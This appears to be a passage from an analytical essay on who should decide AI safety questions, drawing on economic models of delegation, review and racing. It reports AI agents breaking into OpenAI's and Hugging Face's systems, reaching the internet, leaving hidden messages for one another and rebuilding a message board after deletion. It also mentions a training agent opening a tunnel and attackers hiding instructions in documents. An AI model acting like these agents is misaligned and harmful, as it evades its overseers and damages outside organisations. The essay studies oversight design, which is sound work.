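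**People close to a system can't pass their knowledge on in time.** Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If nobody has written the knowledge down, a company can pay someone to do it. But some knowledge may be impossible to write down, and the company may only discover which by trying.

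In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's judgement can be written down as criteria. They collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as whether a software project accepted a change to its code or a conference accepted a paper. They then compared the accuracy of predictions based on written criteria with that of a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. By their summary, criteria could express at least 85% of people's preferences in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, although they missed up to 28% on some coding tasks. For peer review, fiction and humour, the share was between 61% and 85%. Deciding whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough may be more like peer review than like approving a code change, so it may be one of the harder judgements to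 write down.

The researchers' method suggests that people can sometimes pass on a judgement without putting it into words, by training a model on examples of it, although the researchers do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. People can also pass on knowledge by moving. Four of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser involved staff who moved for a long period. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that nobody had succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built the laser. If that holds for safety knowledge, a head of research who calls the engineer will learn more than one who waits for a summary from two managers. That is a reason to have fewer people between them, which a company can do without changing who decides.

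Lack of time is harder to overcome than the difficulty of putting knowledge into words. Nobody can second staff or train a model during an alert, but a decision about release takes weeks or months. An engineer who can't explain a worry in that time can at least show colleagues the cases that caused it.

A decision-maker needs more than knowledge, so the people who know a system best should not automatically decide. The physicists who understood the laser best kept some of their knowledge from rivals, and the weapons designers had a stake in what they told their interviewers. An engineer who wants a run to finish before a deadline has a similar conflict of interest. Economists have modelled how valuable local knowledge must be to outweigh such conflicts. A judgement that nobody can explain is also hard for others to check. Even an engineer who knew exactly how likely a harm was would not,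 for that reason, have the right to accept it for the people who would suffer it.

Hayek left room for someone else to make the decision. He said that society can use local knowledge only if decisions are left to the person who has it "or are made with his active coöperation". The weapons laboratories used something like this cooperation. An individual could propose a design, but it went into production only after intensive review by colleagues, and one designer guessed that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test. The reviewers had years of experience, so they could criticise a judgement that its author couldn't fully explain. Reviewers without that experience would be much less useful, but that is a better argument for using expert reviewers than for having no review.

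### Judgement in training and testing

Training a large model takes much practical judgement. *OPT* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes how researchers at Meta trained a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Sometimes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, rose sharply and didn't recover. The team then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller. They published their logbook, which records what they did and when, but it is less useful for learning to recognise whether a rise in the loss will pass or ruin the run.

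Engineers can become good at keeping a training run alive because they soon see whether the loss recovers. But an engineer who wrongly dismisses evidence that an agent is trying to get round its restrictions may never find out. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, skill at keeping a run alive is therefore a poor guide to whether an engineer will notice an agent misbehaving, though the same person often has to do both.

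It is also hard to get a model to show everything it can do in a test, a task researchers call elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the tester gave it poor instructions or tools. The developer has usually spent months learning how to get good results from its model, so an outside tester starts at a disadvantage. In a test for dangerous abilities, an outsider who fails to draw one out will make the model look safer than it is.

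Suppose an outside organisation tests a company's new model twice on a set of interactive puzzles, changing only the harness, which is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The model solves 60% of the puzzles with the standard harness that the organisation uses for every company's models. It solves 95% with a harness that includes context management designed by the company.

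A model's context is the material it can take into account at one time. It fills up over a long puzzle, and context management determines what the model keeps, shortens or drops. The 60% figure is fairer for comparing models because every model gets the same harness, but it is far below the limit of what this model could do.

The company's engineers know something about running their model that raises its score by 35 percentage points. In the example, the outside organisation gets the higher score too, because the company has turned that know-how into software that others can run, so the gap is a weaker reason for leaving tests to developers than it first seems. The engineers may have needed a great deal of tacit knowledge to design the software, but the testers don't need that knowledge to use it, just as a physicist could use a banister rail without learning to machine electrodes.

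The knowledge the testers would otherwise lack is closer to what Collins calls relational knowledge, which the developer can share if it chooses. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer, and they can't tell whether it has an even better harness that it hasn't shared. The size of the gap in this example is made up, and it could be much smaller or larger in a real test of hacking or biology. Acquiring the remaining skill depends partly on access and practice.

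Reading transcripts may involve more knowledge that is hard to write down. Someone who has read thousands of them may notice that an agent gave up on a task too easily, or that its explanation doesn't fit what it did. A company can test whether this is insight or habit by planting known cases of misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts and comparing what the experienced reader finds with what a newcomer finds using a written checklist. The company should trust the checklist if the experienced reader does no better. But if that reader does much better, the company has a reason to take his or her doubts seriously, even without an explanation.

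The planted cases have to resemble real misbehaviour, which is hard when nobody has seen the behaviour yet. A company could also train a model on the reader's verdicts, much as Spangher and colleagues trained theirs on human preferences, and use it on the transcripts that nobody has time to read. The model would probably pick up some of the reader's unspoken judgement, but it would also learn the reader's blind spots and apply them to every transcript.

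### What deployers know

Once a company has released a model, the people close to it include those who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether a model is safe depends largely on its context. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary business message, and the harm comes from the link and the sender's false identity. A model that writes the text doesn't have this information, so a developer can't prevent the harm by training the model to refuse harmful requests. An email provider is better placed to stop it because it can examine the link and the sender.

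*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by someone who works in software security, extends this to organisations that adopt AI. The author calls it a "factory-gate fallacy" to think that safety is finished where the model is made. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document so that an agent that reads it pursues the attacker's goal. What happens next depends on which files the agent can open and what it can change, and the deployer decides both. A bank that uses a general model to score loan applications also creates a risk the developer might never have considered. Under the European Union's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to provide competent human oversight, monitor how the system works and keep logs, which they can do without access to the inside of the model.

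Whether deployers use what they know is less certain. The essay cites a survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, in which about half of those working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. The essay also reports that 70% of banking firms use AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12% describe their governance as well defined and properly resourced. In the invented hospital case, a scheduling clerk may know that moving one surgeon's list disrupts three wards, but that knowledge won't protect anyone if the manager who approves the agent's permissions never asks the clerk.

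Deployers also can't see some things that developers can. The essay concedes that research into a model's internal workings requires access that few people outside the developers have. It adds that a developer can often see attack patterns across all its customers, but not when customers run the model through certain cloud services. One hospital might dismiss a strange request as a glitch, while a developer that saw the same request at 40 hospitals would have reason to suspect an attack.

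The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some dangers arise before a system has a deployer. ROME opened its tunnel to an outside machine during training, before any customer had used it. This is consistent with their claim, since the agent could open the tunnel only because its training environment allowed the connection, and that environment was a context too. But the case limits what their claim implies about who should decide, because the developer's own engineers controlled that context, and a deployer's knowledge of its wards or customers would have come too late to help.

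## When to delegate a decision, in simple models

The people who know a system best may have a stake in the decision, such as a deadline to meet. Economists have studied this conflict with mathematical models in which an informed person and the person in charge want slightly different things. Most of these models are about companies in general, and they are far too simple to settle who should decide about any particular AI system, but we can use them to see which facts the answer depends on.

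### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. A superior who finds out picks their preferred project. A superior who doesn't find out approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a project picked at random would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. For example, a head of research who must approve 40 training plans a week but has time to study only 3 has formal but not real authority over the other 37.

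Urgency has much the same effect as overload, since a superior with little time can only check briefly. Deimen and Szalay describe a model in which an informed division honestly reports its conclusions, but not the observations behind them, and another division accepts the advice without question. The outcome is the same as if the informed division had held formal authority. A rule that a senior manager must approve every urgent restart may therefore leave the engineers in control of them.

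The manager could investigate more, but that can discourage the engineers from investigating. Suppose a company needs a plan for containing a new agent, and the best plan is worth 100 to it. An engineer who studies the problem will propose a personal favourite, worth 80 to the company on average. If the manager finds the best plan, the manager overrules the engineer. If neither finds a plan, the company gains nothing. The engineer hates doing work that someone will discard. If the manager has no chance of finding the best plan, the engineer is certain to find a plan, but the engineer's chance falls by one percentage point for every point the manager's chance rises.

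In that case, a manager who never investigates earns the company 80. One who finds the best plan half the time earns it only 70, 50 from the manager's plans and 20 from the engineer's. One who finds it 80% of the time earns 83. In this example, a manager who knows a little about the subject earns the company less than one who leaves it alone, even if the manager's time costs nothing.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should be more willing to delegate a decision when it matters little to them, when they can trust the subordinate with it, or when it is so new that they have no experience to draw on. Containing an unfamiliar kind of agent is a new problem, which favours delegation, but it also matters a great deal, which counts against delegating.

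Their argument applies when people have to work out what to do. When everybody already knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, they note that more checking makes people behave better. A company can therefore audit whether engineers have switched off a monitor without worrying much about discouraging initiative, but second-guessing how they designed the monitor could discourage it.

Subordinates may also withhold information, because helping a manager understand a problem makes the manager more likely to overrule them. In the model, an engineer withholds information if the manager's preferred plan would usually suit the engineer badly, and shares it if their aims are close. For example, a team that expects head office to cancel its run after any odd result has a reason to explain odd results poorly.

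Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the subordinate may start without approval and the superior may stop the work later, at some loss. The superior then intervenes only when the expected loss from continuing is large, so the subordinate keeps more initiative than under a rule of prior approval. This could suit a long training run whose problems build up over days. It would be little use for an agent that can do its damage before the superior reads the first report.

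### The cost of a biased decision

The next model quantifies the harm from the conflict of interest. Suppose a company has to choose how much network access to give a training run, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Every level is equally likely to be the right one, and only the engineer knows which it is. The harm from a mistake is the square of its size, so missing the right level by 0.2 does four times as much harm as missing it by 0.1. The engineer always wants a little more access than is right, by an amount *b*, because more access makes the run go faster.

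If the engineer decides, every decision is off by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If head office decides without a report, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Head office could also ask the engineer and then decide. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the engineer would reveal. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the right level is 0.4. The engineer wants 0.5 and would report 0.5 if head office believed the reports. Head office knows this and would subtract 0.1, so the engineer would exaggerate more, and head office would soon be unable to learn the right level from a precise report.

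A vague report can still be honest. With *b* at 0.1, the engineer can say "low" when the right level is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Head office then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the right level is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. The engineer prefers 0.15 when the right level is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie.

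With *N* categories, the average cost to the company is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where *N* can be at most the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the report with the most categories is the best one for both sides, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

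| Engineer's bias (*b*) | Engineer decides | Head office decides after a report | Head office decides without a report | Engineer decides, up to a fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 (the report is worthless) | 0.083 | 0.054 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a superior should delegate to a better-informed subordinate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the superior's own uncertainty. In this example, delegation is better whenever *b* is below about 0.29, because the engineer's bias does less harm than the loss of detail when head office relies on a report. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the engineer can't make any believable report, but delegation remains slightly better until about 0.29.

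Head office's uncertainty matters as much as the engineer's bias. Suppose head office knows from earlier runs that the right level is between 0.4 and 0.7. Choosing the middle of that range gives an average squared error of 0.0075, which is less than the 0.010 from an engineer with a bias of 0.1. So head office should take over decisions that it has seen many times, even from engineers it mostly trusts, and leave them the unfamiliar ones.

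A superior who can get advice sometimes does better by keeping a decision than by delegating it. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior filters what the junior says, which can make the junior more willing to reveal information, and for some degrees of conflict this works better for the minister than delegating. An AI company could try something similar by sending engineers' reports through a safety officer known to be overcautious.

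In the last column of the table, the engineer may choose any level up to a ceiling that head office sets in advance. The best ceiling in this example is 1 − *b*, so an engineer with a bias of 0.3 may choose anything up to 0.7. The loss is then 0.054, much less than under either full delegation or a central decision. The engineer can still use what they know when the right level is low, and the ceiling limits how far they can exceed the right level when it is high.

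Dessein found that a superior who keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. One likely reason is that an engineer who knows the manager can veto a plan can propose one the manager will barely accept, instead of the one justified by what the engineer knows about the run. This is a reason to announce limits in advance rather than require a manager to approve each plan.

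### Whose losses count

The size of *b* depends on whose losses one wants to avoid. It may be small if it measures how far an engineer departs from the company's interests, because both want a good model that ships on time. A company may depart much further from the public's interests, making *b* larger, because people outside the company bear some of the harm.

Suppose the engineer wants 0.1 more network access than is best for the public, and head office, under pressure from investors, wants 0.3 more. The public's loss is 0.010 if the engineer decides and 0.090 if a perfectly informed head office decides. If head office knows nothing about the particular run, the loss rises to 0.173, because its ignorance adds to the loss from its bias. In either case, moving the decision up to head office is worse for the public, although it might suit the shareholders. Moving it up could instead be better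 for the public if an ambitious engineer wanted to take risks that a company worried about lawsuits would refuse.

If a regulator with no bias and no knowledge of the run made the decision, the public's loss would be 0.083, slightly less than if the perfectly informed head office made it. The regulator could reduce the loss to 0.054 by setting a ceiling of 0.7 and letting the company choose below it. But the regulator would have to know the company's bias to choose that ceiling.

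In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) similarly model regulators and AI companies as players in a Stackelberg game, where a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will see the move and make its own best response. The company tries to maximise its commercial return, and the regulator tries to limit harm without discouraging innovation. Zhang and colleagues match one choice of leader to civil uses of AI and the other to safety-critical and military uses, and suggest that the choice could also depend on how capable the systems are. But moving first helps only a leader who can predict the response, and they acknowledge that officials struggle to keep up with the technology.

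### Decisions that have to fit together

So far each decision has been independent of the others. Suppose instead that two teams train agents on the same cluster, and each sets its own network rules. If the rules don't match, an agent from one team might escape through the other team's machines. Each team knows what its own training run needs, but its rules also have to match the other team's.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that leaving decisions to division managers can be better than centralising them, even when coordination matters a great deal. In the model, the managers of two divisions either report to headquarters, which decides for both, or talk to each other and then decide separately. The more coordination matters, the less attention headquarters pays to local differences, so managers exaggerate those differences and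 their reports become less informative. When the managers decide separately, a greater need for coordination makes them listen to each other more carefully, because a mismatch would hurt them both.

Headquarters still learns more from the managers than they learn from each other, but the gap shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Letting the managers decide separately can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, if their interests are close enough. Headquarters does better when the managers strongly favour their own divisions and the need for coordination is large.

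Alonso and colleagues give the example of General Motors. In 1923 its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while the division managers kept their authority. A committee like this might be enough for two teams at one AI company, since both suffer if an agent escapes. Rival developers share fewer interests, so the argument for leaving coordination to them is weaker.

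### Two reviewers

Even people with no conflict of interest make mistakes, and different decision rules combine those mistakes differently. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project alone, and a project that one rejects can go to the other.

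Suppose two reviewers judge whether AI systems are safe to release, and each passes 20% of bad systems and 80% of good ones. If they judge independently, both will pass 4% of bad systems on average (20% of 20%). The figures change if their mistakes tend to coincide, perhaps because they rely on the same test results. The last two columns below assume that the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and judges independently otherwise.

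| Rule | Bad systems released, independent reviewers | Good systems released, independent reviewers | Bad systems released, second copies half the time | Good systems released, second copies half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one reviewer | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 64% | 12% | 72% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 96% | 28% | 88% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a release, rather than just one, prevents more bad releases but also blocks more good ones. The two rules differ only when the reviewers disagree, so the better rule depends on whether a system with mixed reviews is worth releasing. With independent reviewers, good and bad systems are equally likely to get mixed reviews (32% of the time), so a disagreement doesn't change the probability that a system is good, and the choice depends on the stakes. Suppose 90% of systems are good, and releasing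 a good one gains 1 unit. The company should let either reviewer approve if releasing a bad system loses 5 units, but require both if it loses 20.

Copying greatly reduces the value of the second reviewer. When both must approve, the chance of releasing a bad system falls from 20% to 12%, but without copying it would fall to 4%. If the second reviewer always copied the first, the chance wouldn't fall at all. An AI company that has two committees read the same summary from the same monitoring software may have much less protection than two independent reviews would give.

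Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the approval rule. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers who choose their standards rationally are stricter in a polyarchy, where nobody rechecks an approval and the other reviewer has already rejected some of the projects. They are more lenient in a hierarchy, since each knows that the other is checking too. Leniency can be sensible because it blocks fewer good systems. But if two reviewers each relax until they pass 45% of bad systems, requiring both approvals lets through about 20%, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

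Changing the default may make less difference than it seems. Sah and Stiglitz point out that letting either reviewer approve a project gives the same results as letting it go ahead unless both object. But the two rules require different communication, so a lost approval can delay a release under the first rule, while a lost objection can allow one under the second.

### Ten people who can stop a run

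The cord on Toyota's production line follows a one-no rule, under which a single objection stops the work. Suppose any of ten engineers may halt a training run. Each has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm during a harmless run. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten miss a danger is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the team catches about 97% of dangerous runs. It also stops about 18% of harmless ones.

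If 10 runs in 1,000 are dangerous, the team will stop almost 10 dangerous runs and about 181 harmless ones. Whether the rule is a good one depends on the losses. If a halt loses 1 unit and a missed danger loses 1,000, the false alarms lose about 181 units and the catches save almost 10,000. A manager who sees only that about one stop in twenty was justified might still decide that the engineers were too cautious.

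Requiring two of the ten to object would reduce detection to 85% and false alarms to 1.6%. Over the same 1,000 runs, it would avoid about 165 false alarms and miss about 1.2 more dangers. The result is worse overall if a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm, but better if it does 20. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how much agreement a committee should require. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that requiring only one yes, or requiring unanimity, is usually inefficient. These comparisons leave out the time it takes to find a second objector. That delay matters less if the company requires a second opinion only to extend a short stop, much as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for outside supervisors.

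Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, notes that engineers have proved they can make a machine as reliable as they like from unreliable parts by adding more of them. Complete reliability, however, would take an infinite number of parts. A company that adds people to its checks faces a tighter limit if those people make the same mistakes. If all ten engineers watch the same dashboard and react in the same way, the team catches 30% of dangers, the same as a single engineer.

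### Five developers who can release

A one-yes rule lets anyone go ahead alone. Suppose five well-meaning developers have each built a similar dangerous system and will release it only if they think it safe. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their judgements are independent, the chance of at least one release is 41%.

When each member of a group can act alone, and each follows their own judgement of the common good, the group will act more often than it should, because the most optimistic member effectively decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it with an auction, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so has often paid too much. Schubert (2022) lists examples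 such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility of one country trying to cool the climate by itself.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. The group could deliberate, vote, or expect its members to defer to one another. If a majority of the five developers had to agree, the chance of releasing the dangerous system would fall from 41% to less than 1%. Without a vote, the developers could demand stronger evidence, but each would have to cut its own chance of error from 10% to about 2% to bring the group's chance of error down to 10%.

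A rule that gave each developer a veto would have the opposite fault. If each had a 10% chance of misjudging a safe system as dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time. The curse is therefore an argument against letting one person decide alone, whether to release a system or to halt it. A mistaken short halt is a smaller problem than a mistaken release, because the others can reverse the halt, whereas nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it.

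*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has mostly turned out well, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues as conceding that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general habit of conformity, which would have held back many good ideas. It applies less to dangers whose worst outcome hasn't happened yet, because the historical record can't include that outcome.

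The 41% figure also depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five developers used the same flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be 10%. Shared information makes a second reviewer less valuable but also makes a lone mistaken release less likely.

### Hidden motives, missing evidence and rare disasters

Head office rarely knows an engineer's bias. Suppose it thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average loss from delegating is then 0.080, which is barely better than deciding without any information. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so it would be only 0.040 if every engineer had the average bias of 0.2. Companies should therefore worry more about a few people under heavy pressure than about a mild bias that everyone shares.

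Uncertainty about motives also affects which reports are believable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a result by Morgan and Stocken, in which an adviser with no bias can report low values precisely but not high ones. In the network example, an engineer who asks for very little access is believable, because a biased engineer would ask for more. An engineer who asks for full access may be honest but can't prove it by talking.

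*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which claims can't be verified with models in which people can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Logs from a training run are closer to the second case if nobody can alter them. A head office that can demand complete logs depends less on the engineer's motives, but it still has to know which logs to ask for.

An engineer can also avoid learning things that he or she would rather not report. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the adviser has to pay for information, and found that the adviser then passes on everything he or she has learned. But it makes sense for the adviser not to pay for details that would be useless or inconvenient to reveal, so a company might receive completely honest reports from engineers who never ran the most worrying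 test.

The bias may also grow with the danger. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, the person in charge faces an extra penalty, perhaps political, for departing from the usual decision. They almost agree with their adviser when the news is ordinary and disagree most when it is extreme. Suppose a manager is willing to move only 60% of the way from the usual decision to the right one. If the usual level of precaution is 0.5 and the right level is 0.6, the manager falls short by 0.04. If the right level is 1, the shortfall is 0.2. Here the manager is the biased one, and the engineer has the better judgement when the danger is extreme.

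Squared losses make the mathematics easy but can obscure the risk of a disaster. With a bias of 0.1, the average loss per run is 0.010 under delegation and 0.083 under a central decision made without a report. Suppose that delegated runs also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident with a loss of 1,000 units. This adds 1 unit to the average loss per run, about 100 times the loss from the engineer's bias. If central decisions halved the chance of an accident, they would reduce the average loss by 0.5 units per run, much more than the 0.083 lost through head office's ignorance. If that ignorance made accidents more likely, the case for delegation would become much stronger.

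A company would be slow to learn from experience which was true. If it delegated 500 runs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no accidents.

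## The case for central authority and the objections to it

A company that has trained 500 agents without an accident can't tell whether it has been careful or lucky. A body that watched every developer would have more runs to learn from, and could make all of them act on what it learned. The case for central authority goes roughly like this:

1. When a frontier developer makes a serious mistake, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
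2. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even a cautious one goes faster than it thinks wise.
3. Warning signs are scattered, and each team or company sees only a few of them.
4. A central body can bind all the developers and collect the signs from all of them.

Therefore a central body should make the most important safety decisions.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a central body can also make mistakes, and its mistakes might be worse than the ones it prevents.

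### The race between developers

Many people in the industry accept the premise about competition. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, said that companies and countries each have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if a slower pace would be better for humanity (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*).

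Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the letter sound more drastic than it was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with support from a third party. Some signatories doubted even that option. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

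In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded assessors. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wanted developers to keep training models, but to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

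By November he was proposing legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded assessors, and for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, others in the industry replied that companies should focus on getting the engineering right internally and let independent evaluators question them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

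An example shows why a company might race and still want a rule against racing. Suppose two developers can each go slowly or fast. If they choose the same speed, each earns 10. If only one goes fast, it earns 14 and its rival earns 4. Each fast developer also causes 12 units of expected harm, of which 1 falls on itself, 1 on its rival and 10 on everyone else. The table gives one developer's result after subtracting the harm it bears or pays for.

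| Developer's choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast | Rival goes slowly, each pays for all the harm it causes | Rival goes fast, each pays for all the harm it causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 10 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Go fast | 13 | 8 | 2 | −2 |

If developers don't have to pay for harm to others, each does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and end up with 8 instead of the 10 they would get if both went slowly, while everyone else loses 20. A rule that forced both to go slowly would benefit even the developers.

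Making developers pay for all the harm would also stop the race, without a central body having to decide any technical question. This is one reason to take seriously the complaint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) that debates about AI risk neglect ordinary corporate liability. But liability only works if courts can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. In the example, a developer that could pay for only 3 of the 12 units would go fast again. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents like OpenAI's could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which few companies could cover. Liability is therefore a good alternative to central decisions for moderate harms, but not for the largest ones.

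The result also depends on how much a lead is worth. If a developer earned 10.5 instead of 14 by going fast while its rival went slowly, it would do better to go slowly too, and the two might manage without a regulator. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

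A national regulator can stop a race between companies in its own country, but that country may then be like the developer that slows down alone. Only an international body could bind everyone, and most current proposals for one wouldn't give it that power. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports a declaration by 22 countries that AI must remain under human direction. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability, but such an institution couldn't necessarily order any state to stop.

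### Who noticed what before the Hugging Face breach

Several weak warnings can amount to a strong one if somebody combines them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new training method makes agents break out of their restrictions. Each of five companies sees an odd event that is three times as likely if the method is dangerous as if it is harmless. Each company alone should raise its estimate to about 3%. Someone who knew about all five events, and had reason to think them independent, should raise it to about 71%. If every company's rule was to halt at 5%, none of them would halt, even though the combined evidence would put them all well above that threshold.

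The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tests the claim that signs are scattered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a person directing the individual steps.

The earliest known sign appeared inside OpenAI on 8 May, when an agent tried to attack an internal software service, failed, and discovered that it could leave files there, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). By 13 May, agents had also used two hijacked user accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the evidence only in September, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already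 disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the activity went beyond what the company had described.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents had reached the internet from inside OpenAI by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed. Whatever that team did in response, a model that began training on 11 June could still use the internal software in which earlier agents had left messages for one another. On 4 July the agents overloaded this software and caused an outage. According to Willison, staff repaired it and deleted the messages. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the agents built a new message board within days of evaluations restarting. The breach happened later in July.

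OpenAI's engineers saw the traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had been part of the attack.

The signs were therefore scattered both within OpenAI and between the two companies. A central body would have helped little with the signs within OpenAI. OpenAI could halt its own evaluations without a regulator's permission, and a regulator with the power to halt them would have had no reason to do so unless someone had told it about the traffic. According to the table of contents of OpenAI's technical report, safeguards from its commercial products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but the company had switched off such safeguards to measure what the models could do. The company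 plans to centralise its incident response, which gives more authority to its own centre but none to any body above it.

A duty to report would have been more useful than a power to halt training runs. If developers had to report every case of an agent reaching the internet without permission, the team that noticed in May could have filed a report without understanding what the traffic meant. The recipient might not have understood it either, since even people who knew the system did not. But a recipient who also had a report of strange files arriving at Hugging Face might have connected the two, without needing any power over training runs.

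A central body might still have to compel companies to share the information. Reuters found that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 records of its own evaluations, and it found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A voluntary scheme would depend on companies reporting embarrassing incidents early. The incident is fairly good evidence that a central body should have the power to demand reports, but much weaker evidence that it should have the power to approve each run.

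It also supports requiring separate approval before evaluations restart. After the outage on 4 July, someone outside the team could have refused to let evaluations resume until the staff could explain what the agents had been doing. This might have prevented the breach, although that is easy to say in hindsight. A safety office inside OpenAI could have done this just as well as a regulator, and probably sooner.

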